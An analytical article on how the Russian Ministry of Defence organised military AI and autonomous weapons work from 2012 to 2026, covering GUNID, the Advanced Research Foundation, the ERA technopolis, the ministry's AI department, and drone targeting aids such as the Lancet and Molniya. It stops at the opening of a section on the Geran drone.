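# Who directs military AI at the Russian Ministry of Defence, and Russia's position on autonomous weapons

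## How the ministry organised its AI and robotics research, 2012 to 2018

The Russian Ministry of Defence runs the country's armed forces, buys their weapons and funds much of the research behind them. Part of that research concerns artificial intelligence (AI), software that recognises images, plans routes, sorts intelligence or, most contentiously, helps a weapon choose what to attack. Several bodies shared this work between 2012, when Sergei Shoigu became defence minister, and 2018. The most important were a research directorate inside the ministry, known by its Russian initials GUNID, and a state foundation outside the ministry that could propose ideas to it.

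### The chain of command

Russia's president is commander-in-chief and appoints the defence minister. The minister's deputies each oversee a field, such as procurement or military education. The General Staff, whose chief is also a first deputy minister, plans and directs operations. The main directorates, large offices that each cover one subject, do the specialist work.

Main directorates sit at different places in this structure. In 2018 Colonel General Khalil Arslanov was both head of the Main Directorate of Communications and a deputy chief of the General Staff, according to the biography *Арсланов Халил Абдухалимович*. The missile and artillery directorate comes under a chief of armament instead. Because a directorate's title doesn't show who gives it orders, it is difficult to tell who directs GUNID.

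### Degrees of autonomy

A person steers and fires a remote-controlled weapon over a radio link. The ministry tried out one such weapon in Syria, a tank-like robot called the Uran-9.

In a partly autonomous system, software takes over some of the steps. Chatham House, the London policy institute, cites Russian news reports on one such system, the Bylina, which directs the jamming of enemy electronics. It picks out radios, radars and satellites, decides how to suppress them, and passes orders to command posts and jamming stations.

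A fully autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The Russian example from these years is only an announcement by the arms maker Kalashnikov, which promised a range of "autonomous combat drones" that would identify targets and make decisions on their own, as the American analyst Samuel Bendett reported in *In AI, Russia Is Hustling To Catch Up* (2018). According to Chatham House, all of Russia's drones and ground robots except experimental prototypes were still remotely operated as of 2021.

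Autonomy and AI are also different, and Russian writers have separate words for them. Zysk (2023), in *High Hopes Amid Hard Realities*, explains that *avtomatizatsiya* covers automated, remote-controlled and semi-autonomous weapons, which Russia has built since Soviet times. *Intellektualizatsiya* means adding machine learning (software that improves from examples), and here Russia is less advanced. Zysk finds some confusion in Russia about what counts as AI, so an official's announcement of an "AI weapon" may be little guide to how autonomous the weapon is.

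The military had also not settled how much autonomy it wanted. In *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in Russia*, Edmonds, Bendett and colleagues (2021) found a prevalent view that an operator must stay in the decision cycle, for both military and ethical reasons. They also found Russian writers who thought total autonomy was inevitable in future war, partly because of what they believed the United States intended.

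### GUNID, the ministry's research directorate

GUNID's full name was the Main Directorate of Research and Technological Support of Advanced Technologies (Innovative Research). Zysk dates its creation to February 2013, which fits press reports of a reorganisation that spring. The Moscow Times' *Defense Ministry Creates New Research System* (2013) reports that in April General Yevgeny Cherdakov, head of the ministry's analytical and information centre, told journalists about a new system for finding breakthrough technologies across the country. Shoigu had authorised the system at the end of 2012, and it grew out of the Defense Solutions Bureau of 2010. Cherdakov credited the bureau with eight projects that became firm orders in 2012.

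The system included headquarters units in Moscow, centres in cities such as St Petersburg, Novosibirsk and Vladivostok, and the ministry's robotics research institute. Cherdakov said its main goal was technical superiority in fields with military uses. The newspaper did not name GUNID, so the link between the directorate and Cherdakov's system is an inference based on the matching dates and task.

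It is less clear whom GUNID reported to. The best evidence is that on 19 April 2019 Deputy Minister P.A. Popov approved the ministry's method for deciding which projects and technologies count as innovative, according to *Technique of Conducting Examination of Initiative Works Regarding Relevance and Expediency* (Pankov, Smirnov and colleagues, 2021). That makes Popov the most likely supervisor of the directorate at that date, but the evidence is thin and does not extend back to 2013.

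Zysk describes the directorate's job as organising development, supporting scientific and technical programmes, and monitoring new technology at home and abroad, especially anything that might threaten Russia's security. By 2020 its network included more than 1,200 companies, universities, institutes and other organisations.

A military need could become a funded project in more than one way. Usually, officials write a technical assignment that specifies what a weapon must do, and contractors carry out research and then development. Kovalevsky (2024), in *Совершенствование механизмов реализации научно-исследовательских работ, направленных на создание передовых образцов ВВСТ*, reported on a July 2024 meeting of the defence committee of Russia's upper house. V.N. Yarmolyuk of the Tactical Missiles Corporation said there that the assignments took too long to write and were sometimes of low quality.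 I.V. Kirillov of the state audit office criticised the number of changes to them and the repeated extensions of deadlines.

Alternatively, a developer could start work without state money and offer the result to the ministry, which then had to decide whether it wanted the work. Pankov and colleagues, who worked at a defence contractor and one of the ministry's own institutes, wrote that at the start of 2021 the ministry still had no formal method for judging whether such work was relevant, new, mature or feasible.

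Pankov and colleagues proposed a common method for assessing projects. Each expert scores a project from 0 to 1 on several criteria, the scores are multiplied by fixed weights and added up, and the experts' totals are averaged. Expected military effect has the largest weight, at 0.30, followed by breadth of possible use at 0.25. Novelty, fit with official priorities, and technical level (which includes cost and time) each have a weight of 0.15. A project that scores 0.70 or above is worth pursuing, one below 0.30 is not, and the rest go to further review. If Pankov and colleagues are right that no common method existed, the ministry had been sorting outside ideas without one for eight years.

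The competition of early 2018 is the clearest example of GUNID's work on AI. The ministry wanted AI for robots but had no finished specification, so it invited "designers of robotics technologies" to compete. GUNID was to select the winning designs, with special attention to big data, machine learning and machine vision (software that interprets camera images). Bendett described the contest before GUNID had chosen, and it remains unclear who won, how much funding followed and whether any design was used in a weapon.

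Zysk describes GUNID as the former name of the Main Directorate of Innovative Development (GUIR) and traces GUIR back to February 2013, which suggests a renaming rather than a merger. The change probably happened between 10 September and 1 November 2021. *Osadtchouk Alexandre Vladimirovitch* (2023), the Russian Ministry of Defense's official biography of General Alexander Osadchuk, gives these as the dates he was appointed head of GUNID and then head of GUIR.

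The biography survives as a French copy on a private blog, which is a weak source for an official record. C4ISRNET's *Russia military to develop weapons using artificial intelligence* (2022) gives it some support, identifying Osadchuk as head of innovative development when he announced the ministry's new AI department in August 2022. That report relied on the state news agency TASS.

| Dates | Head | Source |
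|---|---|---|
| February 2013 to 9 September 2021 | Not established | None with dates |
| From 10 September 2021 | Alexander Osadchuk, as head of GUNID | Russian Ministry of Defense |
| From 1 November 2021; still in post in August 2022 | Alexander Osadchuk, as head of GUIR | Russian Ministry of Defense; C4ISRNET |

The gap is awkward, since it covers the whole period in which Shoigu's ministry set up its AI work.

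### The Advanced Research Foundation

The Advanced Research Foundation, which some translators call the Foundation for Advanced Studies, dates from 2012 and started work in 2013. It operates under the Military-Industrial Commission, which reports directly to the president (Bendett, *Here is How the Russian Military Is Organizing to Develop AI*, 2018). President Vladimir Putin appointed its first head, the retired Lieutenant General Andrei Grigoryev, in early 2013 (The Moscow Times, *Military Research Agency Chief Appointed*, 2013). The foundation therefore did not answer to the defence minister.

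In an interview with Mind Matters (2020), Bendett compared the Foundation to DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research. The Foundation develops breakthrough technologies and proofs of concept, whether or not the armed forces field them. Cherdakov had promised in 2013 that the ministry's own system would not duplicate the Foundation's work, because the ministry would concentrate on military technology.

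The boundary was less clear in robotics, where the Foundation ran tests and the ministry also had its own testing centre. The Foundation used the Nerekhta ground robot to test cooperation with other ground and aerial machines, and another ground robot, the Marker, to test computer vision, self-navigation and swarming.

Transferring results between the Foundation and the ministry seems to have been the weak point, and it remained so. At the July 2024 meeting that Kovalevsky covered, the Foundation's deputy director, I.A. Sidorov, said work to improve its dealings with the ministry was continuing. Kirillov, the auditor, wanted less bureaucracy at the Foundation and more of its results put to use.

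In March 2018 the Foundation proposed that the ministry standardise its AI development along four lines:

- image recognition
- speech recognition
- control of autonomous military systems
- information support for a weapon's life cycle

Only the third is directly about autonomy, though a machine would also need image recognition to find a target. These were proposals, which the Foundation had no power to impose on the ministry.

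### The ten-point plan of March 2018

Bendett estimated that Russia's annual domestic investment in AI was probably around 700 million rubles, or $12.5 million, compared with billions in the United States and China. He thought the ministry's leaders hoped to compete through better organisation because they could not match their rivals' spending. In March 2018 the ministry held a conference on AI with the Ministry of Education and Science and the Russian Academy of Sciences, and Shoigu called on civilian and military designers to work together. Officials then published ten recommendations, which Bendett set out in full.

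| Recommendation | Who was to act |
|---|---|
| 1. Form a consortium on AI and big data | Academy of Sciences, with the defence, education and industry ministries |
| 2. Set up a fund for algorithms and programs, to supply expertise on automated systems | The same four bodies |
| 3. Create a state system for training AI specialists | Education ministry, with the Academy and the defence ministry |
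| 4. Build an AI laboratory at the ERA technopolis, the ministry's new research campus | Defence ministry, with the federal science agency, Moscow State University and a research centre |
| 5. Prepare a National Center for Artificial Intelligence | Academy and the Advanced Research Foundation |
| 6. Monitor AI research worldwide | Defence and education ministries and the Academy |
| 7. Hold war games on how AI changes military operations | Defence ministry |
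| 8. Design a system for checking that AI products meet requirements | The Foundation, with the Academy, the education ministry and the federal science agency |
| 9. Discuss the proposals at two forums in August 2018 | All interested federal bodies |
| 10. Hold an AI conference every year | Defence and education ministries and the Academy |

The ministry had sole charge of one item, the war games. GUNID is not on the list, which is odd because the directorate was running the ministry's AI competition in the same months. Bendett also noted that the plan had no concrete proposals for bringing in private companies, and cautioned that it was not yet an official roadmap.

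Zysk writes that Russia later carried out several of the plan's recommendations, but does not say which. Two match dated events. The ERA technopolis got its AI laboratory in September 2019, and a national AI centre opened in September 2022. The centre matches the plan less closely, because it is attached to the government and exists mainly to help carry out the civilian national AI strategy. There is no dated evidence on whether the war games, the fund or the compliance checks went ahead.

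Civilian organisations soon took the lead in the wider national effort. According to the American Foreign Policy Council, a later plan for digital technologies had authors from research institutes, universities and companies such as the mobile operator MTS, and did not publicly name the defence ministry. The state-owned bank Sberbank led the AI roadmap that followed and helped draft the national strategy, which Putin signed in October 2019.

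### The Uran-9 in Syria

While the planners were meeting, the ministry already had field results from a combat robot, the Uran-9. It is about the size of a small tank and carries a 30 mm cannon and machine guns. It was designed to let an operator control it from up to three kilometres away, or six when several robots worked as a team. Bendett notes in *Russian Ground Battlefield Robots* (2018) that Yuri Borisov, then a deputy defence minister, confirmed that it had gone to Syria.

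The figures come from A.P. Anisimov, a senior researcher at the ministry's 3rd Central Research Institute, who presented them at a conference in St Petersburg in April 2018. Operators could control the robot from only 300 to 500 metres away among low-rise buildings, at best a sixth of the intended distance. They lost control of it 17 times for up to a minute and twice for up to an hour and a half.

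The sensors could identify targets at no more than two kilometres, and one optical system kept producing false signals. Rollers and suspension springs were unreliable. The cannon had six delays and one complete failure, according to Defence Blog's *Syrian combat trials expose flaws in Russia’s unmanned mini-tank*. The robot had to stop to fire because nothing stabilised its weapons and sights.

Neither account gives the number of vehicles, missions or hours, so a failure rate cannot be calculated from the 19 lost links. Both accounts rely on the same paper, and Bendett added the caveat "if true". Still, the paper's findings deserve more trust than the usual claims about Russian robots, because a ministry researcher was reporting unfavourably on a weapon that its promoters had advertised for two years.

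Anisimov concluded that robots of this kind could not yet do their job in conventional combat, and that unmanned systems would be unable to take part in it effectively for another 10 to 15 years. An operator watching through cameras from a safe distance may struggle to understand what is happening around the machine and respond in time. Until that improved, he wanted the robots used only for single assaults on fixed, fortified positions, alongside other troops and with repair crews nearby.

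His remedies included secure radio channels and highly autonomous navigation that would keep working without satellite signals. In the longer run he expected "smart" robots that could form networks and operate in swarms. Shoigu had recently said that serial production of ground combat robots might begin that same year.

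## The ERA technopolis and the ministry's AI department, from 2018

In the spring of 2018, the ministry was preparing a research campus on the Black Sea coast, the ERA Military Innovation Technopolis, intended to turn ideas into prototypes quickly. A few years later, the ministry added a department to decide which AI technologies were worth developing, and ERA became the place to test them.

### The campus at Anapa

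In September 2017, Putin told the ministry to study the idea for ERA, according to Eurasia Daily Monitor's *Russian Scientists in Military Uniforms* (2018). Shoigu approved a concept that December, and on 25 June 2018 Putin signed Decree No. 364, which set out ERA's goals. *With Era Technolopolis, Russia puts the focus on futuristic research* (Nikolsky, 2018) describes a 17-hectare site in the resort town of Anapa, where the ministry already owned a holiday resort. The ministry planned to open ERA in September 2018 and finish building in 2020.

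ERA has a research cluster for experiments and simulations, an education cluster for cadets and students, and a production cluster for prototypes. According to Zysk, the production cluster includes the Kulibin centre, which makes prototypes and small batches using metalworking shops and 3D printers, and the Lomonosov centre, which designs microelectronics.

ERA began with a wide range of research fields and later added more. *Russia Wants to Build a Whole City for Developing Weapons* (Bendett, 2018) reports that in March 2018 ERA's designated director, Fedor Dedus, named AI, robotics, supercomputers, machine vision, information security, nanotechnology, energy and bioengineering. By 2023 Zysk also listed small spacecraft, underwater sound detection and directed-energy weapons. The editor-in-chief of ERA's journal, *Вестник военного инновационного технополиса «ЭРА»* (2022), opened one issue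 with a column on genetic technologies for identifying biological agents. Andrei Morozov, ERA's deputy head for science and education, said that almost all of the campus's research uses AI as a means rather than an end, which makes it hard to say how much of ERA's work is AI work.

Officials planned 18 laboratories, 800 pieces of advanced equipment and about 1,400 flats. The usual staffing figure is 2,000 scientists, but according to Nikolsky, the ministry's job advertisement listed about 2,000 skilled jobs, only 1,000 of them for researchers. Basic pay was 21,000 to 37,000 roubles a month (then $350 to $600). A bonus for covering unfilled posts could raise that to as much as $1,400, but it would shrink as ERA filled them. It is unclear how many people ERA hired or what the campus cost.

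### Conscripts in the laboratories

Part of the workforce comes from "science companies", military units in which conscripts do research. The armed forces set up the first of these in 2013 with drafted university students, and by mid-2018 about 2,000 people had served in 12 companies. ERA was to have four more. Nikolsky reports 198 conscripts in each, nearly 800 in all, but Eurasia Daily Monitor puts the total at about 200, so 198 may be the total for all four.

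In a recruitment booklet that a Russian university posted in March 2023, ERA Technopolis offered members of its 8th science company a place in a laser laboratory, where they would study how laser light passes through and interacts with materials. They would work with large research organisations and defence firms, speak at conferences on the ministry's behalf and live on the seafront, with a pool and an ice rink. A companion booklet, ERA Technopolis' *8 научная рота ВИТ «ЭРА»*, advertised a computing laboratory that develops Russian hardware and software.

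Outside partners include universities, the Kurchatov Institute (a national research centre) and Dedal, a research and production company belonging to the state nuclear corporation Rosatom. The Advanced Research Foundation planned to run some of its projects at Anapa and help pay for them.

The ministry credited the earlier science companies with more than 127 patents, 700 models and programs, and close to 2,000 research papers, but these totals don't show whether any of the conscripts' work reached a weapon in service. On social media, Nikolsky found former members complaining about hours spent commuting, working as service staff at the ministry's arms fairs, and using research time to update obsolete software. These conscripts had served elsewhere, and ERA could avoid some of these problems because it has its own laboratories and housing.

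### ERA's heads and supervisors

Dedus, a colonel, had been deputy chairman of the armed forces' research committee and deputy head of the Federal Service for Defence Procurement, which the government abolished in 2014. The names of four other heads or acting heads come from OpenSanctions, a database that combines sanctions lists with company registers. It gives no dates for them, so the table lists them after Dedus in arbitrary order.

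| Name | Position at ERA | Known dates |
|---|---|---|
| Fedor Dedus | Designated director, then head | Designated by March 2018; head in mid-2018 |
| Dmitry Gorbatenko | Head | None |
| Anton Malakhovetsky | Acting head | None |
| Oleg Khaibullov | Acting, in a vacant post | None |
| Andrei Morozov | Acting, in a vacant post | None |

Morozov is probably the deputy head whom Zysk quotes. If the three acting appointments were all to the top job, ERA has been without a permanent head several times.

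ERA belongs to the ministry, where GUNID most likely supervises it. In July 2018 Major General Roman Kordyukov, then GUNID's acting head, explained ERA's research programme to the Russian press. Osadchuk later took over the directorate. Zysk writes that the directorate, later renamed GUIR, coordinates the ministry's whole network of innovation centres.

It is less clear which deputy minister was responsible. Pavel Popov, who approved the ministry's method for selecting innovative projects in 2019, had earlier described the plans for the campus to the military newspaper *Krasnaya Zvezda*, according to OE Watch's *A Militarized Silicon Valley in Russia*. Ruslan Tsalikov, the first deputy minister, gave the building schedule in 2018. Aviation & Defence Universe's *Deputy Defence Minister Ruslan Tsalikov distributes innovation awards at ARMY 2021* reports that he also gave awards to ERA's partner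 firms in August 2021. Either man could have been the supervisor, but their public statements about ERA are weak evidence of that.

Mikhail Kovalchuk, the president of the Kurchatov Institute, took charge of ERA's scientific work in 2018. This gave a civilian physicist with long-standing ties to Putin a say over research at a military site. His brother Yuri, a billionaire, is also close to Putin. It is unclear how long Mikhail's role at ERA lasted.

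### What ERA has produced

Dedus promised in June 2018 that ERA would develop new hardware within three years instead of the usual five to ten. The campus opened that autumn, so it should have had its first finished products by late 2021.

By then, on the available evidence, ERA had buildings, laboratories and exhibits. In April 2022 it hosted a ministry exhibition and showed more than 70 projects in AI, medicine, robotics and information technology. According to a May 2022 newsletter from the American research organisation CNA, the 200 participants also discussed artificial muscles, 6G and neural interfaces. ERA's new Machine Learning Center, whose job was to help introduce weapons with AI elements, presented its work on neural networks. ERA said that most of its exhibits that month had already been tested for possible military use.

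This is ERA's own account, and it omits who ran the tests, what the results were and which items the armed forces bought. The AI laboratory and the prototype workshops are documented, and the 70 projects existed at least as exhibits. There is no named weapon that ERA designed and the armed forces adopted. Some of the work may be secret, but ERA has had good reason to publicize any success.

Critics had predicted something like this in 2018. Eurasia Daily Monitor pointed out that the ministry would own the patents and specify in advance what it wanted, leaving researchers with little freedom and no profit motive. Kordyukov had presented the lack of commercial aims as a strength, because each project would have its own customer. Nikolsky worried more about staff, because Anapa is far from Russia's established research centres and private companies could outbid the ministry for its best people.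 Bendett compared ERA to Skolkovo, the "Silicon Valley" outside Moscow that the government launched in 2010 and that had since fizzled out.

By June 2024 ERA had taken on a different job, helping to develop weapons from the "people's military-industrial complex", the Russian name for volunteers and small firms that make equipment for the war in Ukraine. Deputy Prime Minister Denis Manturov held a strategy session on these weapons at ERA that month. The exhibits included ground robots, strike and reconnaissance drones, jamming equipment, exoskeletons and soldiers' gear with AI elements, according to the Russian news report *«Время на доработку — считанные дни»* (2024). Manturov said developers now had days rather than months to modify their designs. Deputy Defence Minister Yunus-bek Yevkurov called ERA a "single window" for new ideas and said its specialists were completing work on promising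 prototypes.

So at least part of ERA's work was now improving and screening other people's inventions. This fits a wider pattern described in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026), a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington. Bondar found that Russian drone innovation tends to start with civilian engineers and volunteers, and that the state pays for mass production only after a design has worked in battle. ERA, which was built to shorten the official development cycle, is less important when the fastest developers work outside it.

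It is unclear what ERA did in 2025 and 2026. An undated directory entry, spbtech.ru's *ERA Fund*, describes a venture fund that offers to invest up to 200 million roubles in a defence or dual-use project and to give developers access to ERA's laboratories and workshops. That would fit the role Yevkurov described, but the entry doesn't list any investments. ERA is on the US Treasury's sanctions list and the US Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts exports to it. Ukraine's military intelligence agency also lists it as an accomplice in Russian aggression.

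### The AI department

Osadchuk announced the AI department in August 2022, but Zysk dates its creation to 2021. Both may be right, since according to the headline of one news report Zysk cites, military leaders were "to set up" such a department. Most likely, the ministry decided to create it in 2021 and had it working by summer 2022.

The ministry had concluded that it was doing too little to put AI to practical use. The new department was to keep a database of relevant AI technologies, assess them and recommend the best to the defence industry. Projects that passed would go to ERA for testing. The department's head, General Vasily Elistratov, also wanted the army to adapt civilian products and defence firms to supply civilian industry with products it could no longer get because of sanctions.

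On 15 June 2023 the department brought together representatives of more than thirty defence companies, research and teaching organisations and military authorities, according to the Institute for the Development of the Information Society (2023), whose board chairman spoke at the meeting. They discussed national standards for AI terminology and for classifying AI systems, changes to officers' degree courses, and software to help commanders direct troops in a conflict. This was useful groundwork, but well short of running a weapons programme. The experts produced proposals, and the institute mentions no decisions.

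The department's place in the hierarchy is uncertain. The head of GUIR announced it and it relies on ERA for testing, so it may well be part of GUIR or report to it, but there is no firmer evidence for this. Elistratov is the department's only known head. Zysk identified him as head in 2023 and he still had the job in August 2024, but it is unclear whether he holds it now.

### "Ahead of our foreign partners"

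Elistratov's best-known statement comes from the Army-2024 arms forum near Moscow. Fox News (2024) quoted him as saying that Russia was "ahead of our foreign partners" in AI despite attempts to isolate it technically. *Некоторые технологии ИИ в России опережают зарубежные аналоги*, a Russian news report dated 13 August 2024, reports a more cautious claim. In it, he said that Russian technologies were ahead "in some aspects" and conceded that the industry was in a difficult technological state. Fox News dated the remark to a Wednesday, but 13 August was a Tuesday, so he may have made the claim twice.

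Rebekah Koffler, a former officer of the US Defense Intelligence Agency, told Fox News it was "highly unlikely" that Russia was ahead of the United States. Koffler thought Russia was almost certainly ahead of Iran and North Korea and might be close to China. Fox News added that Russia had set aside about $54 million for AI in its 2024 federal budget, compared with $1.8 billion in American defence budgets. Neither point is conclusive, because Koffler did not compare particular systems and the two budget figures cover different things.

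According to CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*, the Russian military rates its own image recognition and signal analysis at levels 6 to 9 on the standard nine-level technology readiness scale, where 9 means proven in use. It rates its language processing at 1 to 3, which is still experimental. To compensate, developers use foreign models that anyone can download, such as Llama, Mistral and Qwen. CSIS partly blames the state research institutes, which are good at missiles and other familiar hardware but lack the people and methods for modern software.

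Russia's military AI also relies on foreign hardware. Bondar examined 705 AI-related components recovered from Russian unmanned systems and found that more than half came from companies headquartered in the United States. In *Kremlin Adapting Western Chips for Military AI*, Sokolov judges that Russian-made AI is years behind the West and depends on smuggled chips, but Russia has still fielded weapons that use it.

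Elistratov's claim is therefore wrong as a general statement. The narrower version could be true of some battlefield uses, where Russia has had years of practice, but in these reports he did not name any technology that anyone could check.

### The 2022 Concept on weapons that use AI

The rules for such weapons are mostly not public. Zysk writes that in July 2022 the Russian government adopted a concept for developing and using weapons systems with AI technologies, citing a speech that Russian diplomat K.V. Vorontsov gave at the UN General Assembly that autumn. According to Zysk, the document appears to be classified.

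If it is, outsiders have to rely on Russian officials to learn its principles and whom it binds. They cannot check, for instance, whether it requires an operator to approve each attack or only makes a commander responsible afterwards. An official could fairly describe either rule as keeping humans in control.

Russia's published AI ethics code consists of recommendations and, as Zysk points out, applies only to civilian uses. More than 50 organisations had signed it by May 2022, according to CNA.

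### The Marker and other ground robots

The Advanced Research Foundation's Marker was the obvious candidate to show what Russian ground robots could do without an operator. Zysk lists it among the Foundation's main unmanned programmes, alongside an unmanned tank called the Udar. It is not established how far the Marker drove unaided in tests, whether it ever chose a target itself, or what became of the plans to send it to Ukraine.

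More is known about the robots the armed forces already had. The ministry said in 2021 that it would test a unit of 20 Uran-9s, but CNA thought the invasion of Ukraine might have prevented the test. By May 2022 CNA had found no evidence of the Uran-9 in Ukraine, although the ministry drove it through Moscow in that month's Victory Day parade. The Uran-6, a mine-clearing robot, had appeared in Ukraine only a few times, in areas that enemy troops had already left, because its operator has to stay close by. The ministry adopted two concepts for military robots in 2014, one of them on combat use, but CNA found that in 2022 it still had no concept for using the robots alongside other forces in battle.

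## Military AI and autonomous weapons under Andrei Belousov, 2024 to 2026

In May 2024 Putin replaced Shoigu as defence minister with Andrei Belousov, an economist. By then both armies in Ukraine were flying cheap drones in great numbers and jamming each other's radio links, which had changed what the ministry needed from AI. Within eight months of Belousov's appointment, the ministry had founded an elite drone centre, Rubikon, and he had announced a new branch of the armed forces for unmanned systems.

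### Who answers for AI

The most clearly identified official below Belousov is Dmitry Shcherbinin, the deputy minister who oversees digital and technological development. Kommersant's *«ИИ уже стал фактором военного превосходства»* (2026), an interview published on 24 November, confirms his role but doesn't say when he was appointed. It is unclear which deputies are responsible for drones and for procurement. Yevkurov spoke for the ministry at ERA in June 2024, but that doesn't show he was in charge of drones. It is also unclear who now supervises GUIR, ERA and the AI department, or whether any of them has formally lost powers.

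Some authority over AI has moved above the ministry. In November 2025 Putin called for a national headquarters to coordinate AI across regions and industries, and on 26 February 2026 he created a presidential commission on AI by Decree No. 116. The defence minister sits on it with the director of the FSB, the domestic security service, senior economic officials and representatives of technology companies such as Yandex. Its responsibilities include computing infrastructure, electronic components and Russian language models, all of which the armed forces need. Belousov therefore shares influence over national AI policy with powerful rivals.

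The ministry seems likely to keep its discretion over the weapons themselves. A March 2026 draft law would regulate civilian AI from September 2027, but Bondar notes that it exempts defence and security.

### What Belousov wants AI to do

At the ministry's year-end meeting on 17 December 2025, Belousov said AI would make operations more effective and help commanders at all levels take decisions more efficiently, according to TASS's *Introduction of AI technologies in military requires special attention* (2025). He also said that deliveries of drones with automatic target acquisition and autonomous navigation had begun that year and would grow "exponentially" in 2026, but without a starting figure nobody can check that growth.

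Belousov was more specific when he met Russian war correspondents in June 2026. RIA Novosti's *Белоусов заявил о приоритетности проекта по внедрению ИИ в военную сферу* (2026) quotes him as naming two main uses of AI in drones. One is image recognition with automatic target lock, which keeps a drone on a target after an operator or an algorithm has picked it. The other is navigation, which matters because jamming can cut a drone off from satellite signals. Some Russian attack drones were already navigating optically by March 2025, according to T-invariant's *“Sovereign” Means Military* (2025).

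The neural networks behind both uses need training data, which the ministry collects through a system called DC. Drone units in every grouping of forces, the large commands that run the war in Ukraine, are to load their data into it. The data then go into a "data showcase", which manufacturers can use to train their networks. Belousov said the showcase already existed and was filling up, according to Vesti's *Белоусов рассказал о внедрении искусственного интеллекта в сфере ПВО* (2026). On a visit to the Centre grouping in July, he said the main thing was to process data on board the drone. He called this technically difficult but said engineers were solving it.

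The ministry also uses such data to judge its own crews. *Белоусов рассказал о внедрении ИИ в дроны на пункте управления группировки «Центр»* (2026), a report from that visit by the ministry's television channel, Zvezda, describes a system that has collected and analysed information on drone use since May 2025. Zvezda doesn't name the system, but it is probably DC. Belousov ordered improvements so that commanders could compare crews by type of task. The grouping's staff, prompted by analysts in its formations, had already proposed separate crews for strikes, countering enemy drones and deliveries.

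AI in air defence was one of seven projects that Belousov wanted finished by the end of 2026. He planned to carry it out with at least one civilian company and expected a result by November. Some preparatory work had begun in April, when the ministry started building a shared information system to warn of drone attacks, according to Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *"Витрина данных" и мобильные группы* (2026). As of early December, there was no known announcement that the air-defence project had met its target.

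Progress on Svod, a set of linked digital services for troops, is better documented, though only by the ministry. Svod shows soldiers what is happening around them in the air and on the radio spectrum, and lets neighbouring units exchange target data. The ministry first piloted it in the Centre grouping in 2025, and that December Belousov ordered every grouping to have Svod by September 2026. Shcherbinin told Kommersant that all six were using it by then "to one extent or another", which could mean anything from daily use to a few terminals. He said the next task was to add users and train instructors.

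Shcherbinin was careful to say that Svod informs troops and does not command them. This fits an independent CSIS finding that Russia no longer prioritizes a single, comprehensive automated command system and is putting more effort into software for specific tactical tasks.

He also said that the ministry was introducing AI for use in combat and testing some of it on the battlefield. In coverage of this remark, the headline of RIA Novosti's *В Минобороны рассказали о боевой апробации ИИ для принятия решений* (2026) refers to AI for making decisions, while Kommersant's *В Минобороны рассказали о боевой апробации ИИ-систем* (2026) refers to AI for analysing the situation. Software that sorts reports for a commander would fit both descriptions, so the remark is no evidence that the ministry lets software order attacks.

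### Rubikon and the Unmanned Systems Forces

Russia entered the full-scale war with no organised system for training drone crews, so volunteers trained them instead. The best known of the volunteer networks, Project Archangel, began in 2022 under the entrepreneur Mikhail Filippov and spread to about 20 Russian cities and to occupied Ukraine. Its courses usually last two to three months, whereas some contract soldiers in the regular system went to the front after three weeks of training in total.

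In August 2024 the ministry founded the Center for Advanced Unmanned Technologies, known as Rubikon, modelling it partly on volunteer units. Rubikon took in experienced volunteer units, including "Judgement Day" and "Judgement Night". Its operators go to a sector of the front, fly missions, set up a local drone school and teach standard procedures.

According to Bondar, whose study draws on interviews with Ukrainian military personnel, Ukrainian units reported sudden changes in Russian tactics and better Russian coordination. Rubikon's crews targeted heavy bomber drones, antennas, satellite terminals and supply lines, which keep Ukraine's own drones flying. These reports are stronger evidence than the ministry's praise of its own unit would be, since Ukrainian soldiers have little reason to advertise Rubikon's success. However, the reports don't separate the effect of AI from that of training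 and good equipment.

Belousov announced the Unmanned Systems Forces in December 2024, and the ministry formally established them in 2025 with Rubikon as their leading formation. The new branch is meant to unify command, training and doctrine for drones, and may get its own military academy as early as 2027. It is unclear who commands the branch or Rubikon, or how many people serve in either.

Battlefield experience reaches developers by several routes. Rubikon's instructors see how equipment performs and teach others what works. Drone units upload data to DC for manufacturers. Belousov also asked officers of the Centre grouping for a separate report on the drones they were receiving. Soldiers can report faults in Svod to support centres in each grouping by secure telephone, messaging app or chatbot, and developers then fix them and send an update to every user. Outside the ministry, Archangel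 agreed in August 2025 to help Kalashnikov pick independent developers' drones for mass production.

### One strike, step by step

The Lancet is a loitering munition, a drone that circles an area until it has a target and then crashes into it. Its maker is ZALA Aero, a company with ties to Kalashnikov. Bondar reconstructs how a Lancet works with a reconnaissance drone:

| Step | What happens | Who decides |
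|---|---|---|
| Search | A reconnaissance drone films the area, and software may mark likely targets in the video | Software suggests |
| Selection | The crew at the ground station checks the video and chooses a target | Person |
| Handover | The station works out coordinates and sends them to the Lancet with an image of the target | Software calculates |
| Attack | The crew commits the Lancet to the target | Person |
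| Final approach | The operator can switch on an aid that refines the Lancet's course until it hits | Person switches it on, software steers |

The last step comes from an interview in which a Lancet operator called the aid "Ira" and said it "takes over and does the job". ZALA Aero has also credited the Lancet with hitting a Magura V7, a fast Ukrainian naval drone. Ukrainian specialists who studied the footage thought a person had flown the Lancet to the end, although hitting such a fast target might suggest that software was steering.

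The Molniya is a much cheaper drone made of foam and plywood. The operator picks a target and locks on, then software follows the moving object that stands out from its background and corrects the drone's course. If jamming cuts the radio link, the drone continues its attack and nobody can call it off. The software can't distinguish a tank from a tractor, so only the operator judges what the target is, before locking on.

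This limited kind of AI is probably the most common in Russian service. Every mass-produced version of the Molniya has it. Basic models initially cost about $300, and those with better optics and satellite links cost about $5,000, compared with an estimated $50,000 for a Lancet. In September 2025 Russian forces reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s and 400 Lancets. A locked-on Molniya is not an autonomous weapon, because a person has chosen its target.

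### Lancet, Geran and V2U

The Geran is Russia's version of the Iranian Shahed, a long-range drone that flies one way to its target. Iran supplied the first ones after the invasion and helped Russia build its own at Alabuga, in Tatarstan. CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran* presents it as a weapon that Russia has improved through repeated wartime redesign. By mid-2025, Russian production of long-range drones had grown fivefold in less than a year, according to Military Times' *Behind attacks on Ukrainian cities Russia is building a drone empire* (2025).

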